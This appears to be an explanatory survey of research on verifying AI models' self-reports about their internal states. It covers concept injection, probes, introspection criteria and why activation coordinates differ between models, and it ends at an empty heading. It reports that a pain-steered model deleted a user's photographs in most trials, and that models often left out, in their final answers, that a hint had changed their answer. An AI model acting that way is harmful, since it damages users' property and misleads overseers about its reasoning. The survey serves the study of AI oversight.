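# Can One AI System Verify Another System's Reports About Its Own Internal States?

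## Self-reports, internal states and what would count as verifying one

A self-report is a language model's description of its own workings, such as what it is thinking about, why it gave an answer, how sure it is or how it feels. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) lists some current uses of self-reports, including confidence estimates, emotion questionnaires and developers' published welfare assessments. But models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside the model. One proposed remedy is to have a second model check the report. The model that makes the report is the reporter, and the second model, or a tool built on it, is the verifier.

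In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence to read and, while the model processed it, added the internal pattern for an unrelated word such as "bread". At suitable settings, the model could name the added word when asked what it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence exactly. A verifier that relies on the transcript to judge whether the model really was thinking about bread will probably conclude, mistakenly, that the model made up its answer, because nothing before the answer mentions bread.

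In Lindsey's other bread experiment, he forced the model's reply to be "bread" and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the bread pattern to the model's activity before the forced reply, the model accepted the word as intended, explained how bread had come to mind, and then backed away from the explanation. The claim of intention depended on the model's internal activity, but the explanation was made up. A verifier would be wrong to give one verdict on the whole answer, because the answer contains at least two claims.

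### What there is to check

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most of the work in this field concerns the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods, describes the stream after each layer as the sum of the old stream, the output of attention (which moves information between tokens), and the output of a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The stream at any depth is the input plus everything the layers have added so far.

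Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this space, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers φ. To measure how strongly a concept is present in an activation h, researchers multiply φ and h entry by entry and add the products (φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + …). Lindsey found a direction for each word by recording the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracting the average activation for other words. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation, since researchers have found representations that don't fit it.

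A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a text is sad. Steering means adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations while the model runs, which pushes the output toward that concept. Concept injection is steering that experimenters use to plant a known state, so that they know what a correct self-report would be. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions, many of which match concepts a person can name.

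### What a self-report claims

"I am thinking of bread" is a claim about content, and it is true if the reporter's activations represent bread at the time in question. Verifying it therefore depends on what counts as representing. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations lined up with the aquarium direction. The alignment was stronger when models were told to think about aquariums, but it often stayed above the baseline when they were told not to. By this measure, a model that was told not to think about aquariums and then denied doing so would often be wrong. In Opus 4.1 the signal also faded by the last layer, so a verifier that checked only that layer would have missed it.

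A narrower standard requires that the concept be available for the model to talk about. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that only a privileged part of a model's internal activity is available in this way. The paper's tool measures an activation's average causal effect on later output across many contexts to estimate which concepts the activation is "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it. A verifier that accepts any trace of the concept will pass more reports than one that requires the concept to be available for the model to talk about. Neither standard is wrong, but whoever builds the verifier has to choose one.

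A claim about causes, such as "The hint changed my answer", is true if the model would have answered otherwise without the hint, everything else being equal. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that drifts toward whatever illness the user suggests; an honest account from that model would have to mention the user's suggestion. Experimenters can test such claims by running the model with and without the hint, without examining its activations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Keyword counts found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so the result depends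 heavily on which text one treats as the report. The test shows that the hint mattered, but not the steps by which it changed the answer.

Reports of degree are harder to interpret because "I am 80% sure" could refer to several different facts. It might mean that 80% of answers given with that figure are right, which is a fact about many answers rather than the model's state during this one. It might instead refer to the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or to a separate internal assessment. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a separate assessment in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Word probabilities alone did not account for the stated confidence. Information about confidence gathers at the line break right after the answer, and the model later retrieves it to produce the figure. When the researchers copied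 the activation at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that probes of activations at a single token explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a calibrated confidence measure, and that the two predictions were largely independent. So a verifier that compares a stated confidence of "80%" with the answer's probability may reject a figure that accurately reports something other than that probability.

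Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect the model's behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The paper uses "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour caused by internal emotion concepts, and adds that none of this implies subjective experience. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in its section on inner life, likewise accepts that such states may modulate behaviour much as emotions do in animals, and leaves open whether anything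 is felt. A verifier can therefore check "I am distressed" only as a claim about a functional state, since none of the activation readings described here would settle whether the model feels distress.

Reports of feelings also raise a timing problem that probably affects the other kinds of report. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and took probe readings for the same states before the question and at the start of the answer. Asking for a rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. Where rating and probe were reliably related, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading at the start of the answer explained 13.6%. If a user wants to know the model's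 state before the question, a rating that matches its state afterwards doesn't provide that.

### When a report counts as introspection

A report can be true by luck or because the model memorised it. Lindsey sets four criteria for distinguishing such cases from introspection, and later work has adopted them.

A self-report is accurate if its description is correct. A model's claim to know a fact is inaccurate if the model does not know it. A self-report is grounded if the description depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate but usually ungrounded, since the model learned the sentence in training and would produce it without checking its own architecture.

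Internality requires that the state influence the report through the model's internal processing, not through its own earlier output. Suppose someone steers a model to keep returning to one subject, and after a few sentences the model remarks that it seems obsessed. The remark is correct and depends on the state, but any reader of the transcript could have made it. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to recognise the fact about itself before or while stating it. In Lindsey's example of a failure, a model has begun a sentence with "I am thinking about" when an experimenter stimulates the neurons that make the word "love" more likely. The model completes the sentence as "I am thinking about love". The sentence is true, but the model did not recognise the state until the word appeared.

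Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not show metacognitive representation directly. They test for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, since an urge to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this is too weak. They require both privileged access, meaning that the report must rest on internal information that the input does not reveal, and second-order computation, meaning a representation about another representation. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, and its output would be directly caused by the state, but the rule would not monitor the state as such. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, disagree.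 They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer.

A verifier does not need to settle much of this dispute. The threshold rule's output would be true when it appeared, so a verifier checking whether the activations were altered should accept it. A verifier tests for accuracy, but grounding matters almost as much because it is the reason to expect the next report to be accurate too. Internality determines whether the report provides information that is not in the transcript. The fourth criterion mostly matters for deciding whether to call the model self-aware.

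Researchers may be able to test grounding without knowing whether a report is true. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a controlled setting in which models that faithfully reported their preferences stored them in the same place as the components that appeared to produce the self-reports. So far the method can only distinguish between groups of models, not assess an individual model or statement.

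### Text, activations, and the power to intervene

What a verifier can establish depends on what it has access to. It may see only the reporter's text, or it may see the reporter's activations as well. It may also be able to change those activations and observe the effects.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's self-reports did not identify an induced state that a probe could detect and that affected the model's choices. Ferrara took a direction that earlier researchers had extracted from descriptions of pain, added it to open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, and then asked the models whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials, yet a probe on its activations at the point of the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. When offered a choice between deleting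 a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, the same model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under sadness.

A verifier with only text can still look for contradictions, repeat a question in other words, and, if it may query the reporter again, run the hint test. Ferrara found that an unsteered model could recognise the injected emotion in the steered models' answers, even though the steered models did not report it. But a verifier cannot use text alone to distinguish two internal states that produce the same words. A model's success on text-only tests can also mislead. Singh and colleagues re-examined tasks in which models seemed to predict labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well.

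A verifier with access to activations can look for the state itself, which is what checking a content report requires. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present, though the model may never use it, and that a failed probe may only mean that the probe was too simple. Reading activations therefore gives decent support to "I am thinking of bread" but rather little to "bread is why I said that".

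Being able to intervene closes some of that gap. If the reporter says that a feature drove its answer, the verifier can remove the feature and see whether the answer changes. It can also remove the concept of bread and see whether the report of bread goes away. This is the most direct test of grounding and of claims about causes. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because models often hold information in several places and can still use the copies the verifier didn't remove. Access is also a practical obstacle. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original models because outsiders do not have the necessary access to them.

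Reading activations and intervening on them both raise a problem that text does not. Reporter and verifier can both read English, but an activation has meaning only in relation to the weights of the model that produced it. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. The 500th number in one model's activation therefore has no natural counterpart in another's. A probe avoids this problem because researchers fit it directly to the reporter, but they must decide beforehand what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. A second model could in principle recognise states nobody thought to label, provided it can interpret the reporter's activations. Li notes that a self-explaining model can use the representations it already has,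 while an external explainer must learn an additional alignment. If that alignment is poor, the verifier may find no sign of bread in a reporter that was thinking of bread, and the result will look the same as if the report were false.

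## Testing self-reports against planted states and outside observers

How much a verifier can add depends partly on how often unchecked self-reports are right. Some researchers measure this by planting a state in a model and asking the model about it. Others test whether a model's self-reports contain information about the model that an outside observer could not have worked out.

### How concept injection works

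Lindsey's main experiment begins with 50 randomly chosen words and a direction for each, computed from the model's own activations. The experimenter picks a layer and adds one of the directions to the residual stream there:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the concept's direction and α is the injection's strength. Zou and colleagues scale the added vector by the activation's length (h′ = h + α‖h‖v, with v set to length 1), so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation.

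In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. He started adding the direction at the line break just before this question and kept adding it while the model answered. He also asked the question with nothing injected. A model that always says "yes" would score a hit on every injected trial, so hits are informative only when compared with false alarms, the uninjected trials on which the model claims to notice a thought.

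A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a steered model that mentioned the concept first could infer the injection from its own words. In one reply, the model denied any injection, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer. In another, with "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

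### Results from the Claude models

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models Lindsey tested gave a false alarm in 100 uninjected trials. The 20% rate is close to the highest this set-up allows, because only a narrow range of injection strengths works. The models usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made them talk about the injected concept instead of answering. Under a strong "vegetables" injection, the model ignored the question and said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

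The absence of false alarms depends on how the model was trained and how the question is worded. Some "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. So did the base models, which had learned only to predict text, and none of them had more hits than false alarms. Even Opus 4.1 gave false alarms when Lindsey asked it "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. It said yes on 20% of uninjected trials and 42% of injected ones, and only 2 of the 50 replies on injected trials showed any sign of the right concept.

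An injection might also push a model toward saying "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same directions before unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no" to, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The results may be less clear for open models. Ferrara cites evidence that in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, a general drift toward "yes" answers can explain the apparent detections. *Introspection or entropy*, which reports a replication on an open model, accepts that the experiments are evidence of accurate reports but also tests whether injection shifts the answers to unrelated questions.

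Zou and colleagues altered the activation at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one, so the drift toward answering "yes" could not improve its score. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters all beat the 10% expected from guessing, including when the researchers shuffled the position labels.

### Results from open models

Outsiders cannot inject concepts into Claude, so most later work uses models whose weights anyone can download. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier exchange, whose text was fixed in advance, and stopped before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect it only through the intermediate results it had stored for earlier tokens. When they asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection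 and 0.2% without one, so anyone reading its answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing.

The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper to the prompt, along with a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and to only 0.8% without one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, to find where the model lost the answer. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. Injected and uninjected trials began to differ at about layer 48, and after an injection the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A verifier reading layer 60 would have detected injections that the model did not report.

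The document's effect is harder to interpret than it appears from the headline figure. The researchers tried 24 combinations of question and background text and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on injected and on uninjected trials. The plain question scored 50.1% (chance) with no document and as little as 42% with one of the other documents. The best combination, a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient plus meaningless filler text, scored 84%. Falsely telling the model that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The document that had helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than chance. It should not have lowered accuracy if it simply told models how to use an ability they already had.

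Identifying an injected concept is different from noticing that something was injected. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice at layer 62, it picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". With the same prompt, the model was no better than chance at saying whether anything had been injected. The concept's pattern may simply have persisted and biased the choice of number, without the model recognising it as an injection. The researchers accept that their evidence does not rule this out.

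Training may partly explain why models fail to report planted states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss work on Google's Gemma 3 27B in which removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an unsuccessful attempt to repeat Lindsey's result on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and raises the question of which kind of post-training produces the ability. But according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, other researchers have seen "yes" gain probability in that model's middle layers before the late layers suppress it. The model may therefore have detected the planted states internally even though its answers didn't report them.

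The largest negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered parts of the computation while each model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, asked whether anything had changed, and compared the answers with those from sham runs in which nothing had. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen altered run would produce a stronger report of change than a randomly chosen sham run. The models scored 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing.

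Linear probes on the models' activations could still distinguish altered runs from sham runs, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. They made no errors on held-out runs when Ferrara trained them on activations from the last layer before the answer. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but its stated confidence fell when something had (a score of 0.647). Ferrara also tested a model fine-tuned to report this kind of alteration, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, although the directions in the test had not appeared in its training.

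Ferrara's models are small, and asking generally whether the computation changed differs from asking about a concept. Still, the result fits well with that of *Latent Introspection*. In both studies, the information persists deep into the network but mostly doesn't appear in the answer. A verifier that reads activations would therefore often recover more information about the planted state than the reporter can provide.

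Ferrara's pain study shows that fine-tuning is a limited remedy. With small trained add-ons, models that had almost never named the injected pain learned to report it on 100% of held-out tasks. But when Ferrara trained a reporter on some states and tested it on others, it described many of the new states as nothing and gave most of the rest the names of similar states from its training. So a trained reporter may be excellent at reporting the states its developers thought of but still mislead about others. A verifier that assumed the training had taught general introspection would trust the reporter too much.

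### An observer who sees only text

A verifier learns little from a correct report if anyone reading the conversation could have made it. Ferrara tested for this in the pain study. After a model answered a task under the pain direction, it reported on its state from the same transcript in two conditions, once with the direction re-applied and once without it. In the second condition, the model could rely only on reading its own altered words. The two reports named the same category in 99.7% of trials for Llama-3.1-8B and in all trials for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama named pain correctly in only one setting, in 4 of 120 trials with the direction re-applied and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone.

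In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of the answer it would give to a certain prompt. They trained a second model, the outside observer, to make the same predictions from examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the observer did, although both had equivalent information about its past answers.

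In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to behave differently after it had learned to predict itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, even though they had not trained it on new answers to the hypothetical questions. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues note that a model could do this by simulating itself, privately working out what it would answer and then reporting a property of that answer. This would be a real advantage over an observer, but the model would learn only what it is going to say and might not know anything about how it produces the answer. The ability also needed fine-tuning, so models as people ordinarily use them may not have it.

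*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic problem with the comparison. Two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in how well they predict anything, so one might predict itself better than the other predicts it because of this difference and not because of introspection. A model nearly identical to the reporter would be a fairer observer.

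The paper applied this idea to grammar and word prediction, where a model's internal knowledge is easy to measure because the model assigns a probability to every sentence. The researchers could see which of two sentences a model preferred by comparing their probabilities, and could also ask it which was better. The models' answers were often right about the language, but a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, so the researchers found no sign that the models had special access to their own knowledge of grammar.

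### What privileged access means

Under a "lightweight" definition, a model introspects if its report is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too easy to satisfy. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

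Song and colleagues' test case is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. High temperatures tend to produce odd text. A model that reads its own odd sentences and concludes that its temperature is high may well be right, and the setting did cause the report. But the setting acts only after the network has computed its word probabilities, so the model can infer the temperature only from the words, which another model can also read. The researchers found that models could appear to introspect about temperature by the lightweight standard while failing the researchers' own standard.

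The definition needs its limit on the third party's computation. Without it, no model would ever have privileged access, because someone with a copy of the reporter's weights could in principle recompute everything inside it. The definition also depends on what the third party may look at. Running a trained linear probe takes far less computation than generating a sentence, and Ferrara's probes succeeded where the models' reports were at chance, so those reports fail the test by a wide margin if third parties may read activations. If third parties may read only text, a report of an injected concept can pass even at a 20% hit rate, because they cannot know that the injection took place.

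Singh and colleagues use privileged access in a different sense, requiring that the information in the report not be recoverable from the input, however much computation is used. Their second condition is that the model must compute something about its own representation, and here they differ from most of the other researchers. They point out that sentiment analysis depends on a model's hidden states, but nobody thinks that a model introspects when it calls a film review negative. By the same reasoning, they accept that the self-simulation in *Looking Inward* would meet the first condition but not the second.

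They also describe a fine-tuning experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) that is more favorable to self-reports. The experimenters randomly generated how much weight a model should give each feature of a choice, trained it to choose accordingly, and then asked it for the weights. The models reported them accurately. Because the weights were random, no one could have guessed them from the question. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened, but that would be good enough for a verifier that wants to know whether "I care most about price" is true.

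### Two re-tests

Singh and colleagues began with experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences describing actions, each with a label calculated from the model's activations, then asked it to label new sentences. One kind of label came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations. A model could get these labels right by judging the ethics of a sentence such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", without reading its own activations.

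To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's labels still came from a definite direction in the model's activations, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the text. If the model had been reading its activations, it should still have been able to learn these labels, but its accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common one. For another set of labels, which had no planned connection to ethics, classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model.

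Singh and colleagues found much the same in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who had models predict whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt would influence them more. The labels came in three classes, so guessing would be right about a third of the time on balanced data. Llama 3 70B predicted the strength of its stored belief with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50%. For Gemma 3 27B, the model got 48% and the classifier got 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picks up on something as simple as how common the names are.

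Injected concepts avoid this problem, because the input does not reveal them. But Lindsey's experiment had only normal trials and injected trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but the researchers did not alter its activations.

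Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some hits and very few false alarms when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", but they also labelled gaslit trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and leaned toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did well with two options and failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect that something is irregular without detecting that it happened inside them. Lindsey's results also hint at this. Randomly chosen directions with no meaning led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much higher strength.

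### The replies

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues respond mainly by limiting their claim to "intervention reporting", a causal link between a planted concept and what the model says about it. They do not claim that the model monitors its own thoughts. They do dispute one negative result, Singh and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found little detection when they asked the model without a background document (55% balanced accuracy), but it reached 79% to 94% with any of the documents they used. They have not tested whether the model can tell an injection from an altered input, so the main criticism still stands.

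Zou and colleagues partly answer that criticism. They replaced the candidate tokens in their location test with the concept words and injected nothing. The models' accuracy at picking out the position stayed low, so seeing the word is not enough to produce the effect. But a single word is a much weaker disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so repeating the location test with gaslighting prompts would be useful.

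Confusing injections with prompts also undermines some reports less than others. A model told to be obsessed with bread probably represents bread in its activations. The report "Bread is on my mind" would then be true whether the concept was injected or prompted, and only the claim "someone injected it" would be false in the prompted case. Singh and colleagues say that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where the content came from. They also expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two conditions, and they do not conclude that the models cannot introspect.

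The most recent attempt to resolve this is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published in December by Eleos AI, a research group that studies AI welfare. Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models, examined how the models' answers relate to trained denials of having mental states, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are still models that only their developers can examine, and Shiller argues that researchers with access to them now have to show that these models really differ from the open ones. That seems fair, given how easily the open models' results change with the prompt.

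### What a verifier can assume about a report

Even in the favourable results, a "yes" and a "no" differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Lindsey found a 20% hit rate and no false alarms in 100 trials. That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a cautious verifier would use 3%. The table shows how often a report of an injection would be correct, depending on how common injections are, using these figures and those from *Latent Introspection*.

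| Share of conversations with an injection | 20% hits, 3% false alarms | 39.9% hits, 0.8% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 43% | 85% |
| 1% | 6% | 34% |

In an experiment where half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" is good evidence of one. If the state is rare, as unusual internal states probably are in everyday use, most "yes" reports could be false even though the model almost never raises a false alarm. A "no" is weak evidence in either case. With half the trials injected and a 20% hit rate, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to about 45%. A verifier that checks only reports of unusual states would therefore miss most cases where one is present, so it needs to examine denials as well.

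These percentages apply to particular models, questions and planted states. Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation and that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal use. No comparable hit rate exists for a model that says during a real conversation that it was thinking about bread. Anyone building a verifier would have to measure the reporter's hits and false alarms with the wording users will use, since a change of wording raised Opus 4.1's false-alarm rate from zero to 20%.

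A second model can check a self-report by reading only the conversation when a text-only observer predicts the state as well as a check of the activations does. This seems to be the case for temperature and for many of the labels that Singh and colleagues re-examined. A developer can test whether text is enough by giving the observer and the verifier the same cases and comparing their scores. This comparison also protects against crediting a verifier with reading activations when it is picking up clues in the prompt.

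Text alone cannot show whether a state is present when the text is the same with and without it, as it was in the transcripts on which Ferrara trained the pain reporters.

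## Why two models store the same information in different coordinates

When the transcript doesn't reveal a model's state, a verifier has to read the activations. But a model's behaviour doesn't determine what each number in its activations stands for. Two models can hold the same information and answer every prompt identically, yet a probe that works on one may fail on the other.

### A probe on the wrong model

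In a hypothetical model A, each activation is just a pair of numbers. It encodes calm as (2, 0) and alarm as (0, 1), and its developers have built an alarm probe that fires when the second number exceeds 0.5.

Model B is a copy of A with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The later parts of B are built to use the rotated numbers, so B behaves exactly as A does.

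| State | In A | A's probe on A | In B | A's probe on B | B rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | (2, 0) | silent | (0, 2) | fires | (2, 0) |
| Alarm | (0, 1) | fires | (−1, 0) | silent | (0, 1) |

On B, the probe fires for calm and misses alarm. Calm gives a reading of 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. If B truthfully reported that it was calm, a verifier using this probe would reject the report.

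Rotating B's activations back, from (x, y) to (y, −x), fixes both errors. Rotating the probe instead also works, because B represents alarm as a first number below −0.5. Both fixes require knowing the rotation, and B's answers contain no information about it.

### Rotating a real transformer

Barez and colleagues remark that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact proof. The proof uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or mirrors vectors without changing their lengths. Multiplying the model's table of starting vectors by Q changes each initial residual stream from h to hQ. Before a layer reads the stream, the model divides it by its length. Q leaves that length unchanged, so the result is the old result multiplied by Q.

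Next they multiply the weights that read from the stream by Qᵀ, the matrix that undoes Q:

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

The layer therefore receives the same numbers as before and does the same computation on them. Multiplying the weights that write to the stream by Q rotates each update to match the rest of the stream. Multiplying the final weights, which turn the stream into word probabilities, by Qᵀ cancels the rotation and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because every layer adds to the same stream, the whole network has to use the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) emphasises.

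Some models also subtract the average of the entries before dividing by the length. This subtraction does depend on the axes, because it treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by first moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves the outputs unchanged.

Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated Meta's Llama 2 70B so that its least important directions lay along a few axes, then deleted those axes. This removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the model's performance on their test tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) also rotates models, so that their numbers can be stored with less precision. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), a paper on detecting whether one model derives from another, proves that rotating a language model leaves its outputs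 unchanged and notes that the change can generally go undetected.

A verifier could not find such a rotation by guessing. Specifying a rotation of two numbers takes one angle, but specifying a rotation of 4,096 numbers, a common width for a mid-sized model, takes about 8.4 million. The verifier would have to estimate the rotation from both models' activations on the same inputs.

Within a layer, renumbering the neurons doesn't change the result, but mixing them together generally would, because each neuron applies its function to a single number. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the simplest case, in which swapping the incoming and outgoing connections of two neurons changes the parameters but not the function. For the vectors that attention passes between tokens, *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that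 any invertible change of basis has no effect, provided the next matrix undoes it.

### What separate training adds

B was an easy case because it was a copy of A, so a perfect map between them had to exist. Separately trained models start from different random weights and are unlikely to settle on the same choice among equivalent arrangements. The features researchers extract from activations can also vary between training runs.

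Models from different developers usually differ in width too. If one model's activation has 2,048 numbers and the other's has 4,096, no rotation can map one onto the other. A map from the wider space to the narrower one will lose information unless the wider model leaves some directions unused.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, describe independently trained models as converging on similar content that appears in different coordinates and at different depths, which makes it unclear which layers to compare. They fitted maps between seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and allowing only one source layer per target worsened every retrieval score. A verifier looking for the counterpart of a reporter's layer 20 may therefore find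 it spread over several layers.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a further mismatch. One tokenizer might keep "alarmed" whole while another splits it into "alarm" and "ed", which would give the two models different numbers of activations for the same sentence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, matched tokens by the position of their last character. They used a linear map to feed one model's final activations to another model's output weights, and generated text with the combination. Across 34 pairs of models, the quality of the text correlated strongly (0.898) with the share of tokens that matched exactly.

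### What a map cannot supply

These differences all concern how a model stores information, but a model may also lack the information. Suppose model C records only that some mood is present, so it stores both calm and alarm as (1, 1). A map from A to C is easy to build, since it can send both of A's points to (1, 1). No map from C to A can recover both points, because a map gives only one output for each input.

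Gorbett and Jana found a similar asymmetry in real models. They gave models 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 42% and one with 8 billion scored 58%. When a linear map carried the larger model's activations to the smaller model's output weights, the combination still scored 58%. When a map carried the smaller model's activations to the larger model's output weights, the score was 36%. The larger model's output weights could not supply knowledge missing from the smaller model's activations. The map may also have lost some information, since the score fell below 42%, but with 100 questions a six-point gap could be chance.

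A good score for a map doesn't prove that the source model had the information. Suppose alarm nearly always accompanied the word "fire" in the examples used to fit a map from C to A. The map could learn to output alarm whenever C's activations showed that the text mentioned fire. A large enough map could even predict A's mood from the text. Both would look like successful translation even though the map hadn't detected a mood in C. Planted states help expose this problem because the text contains no clues about them.

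### The linear identifiability theorem

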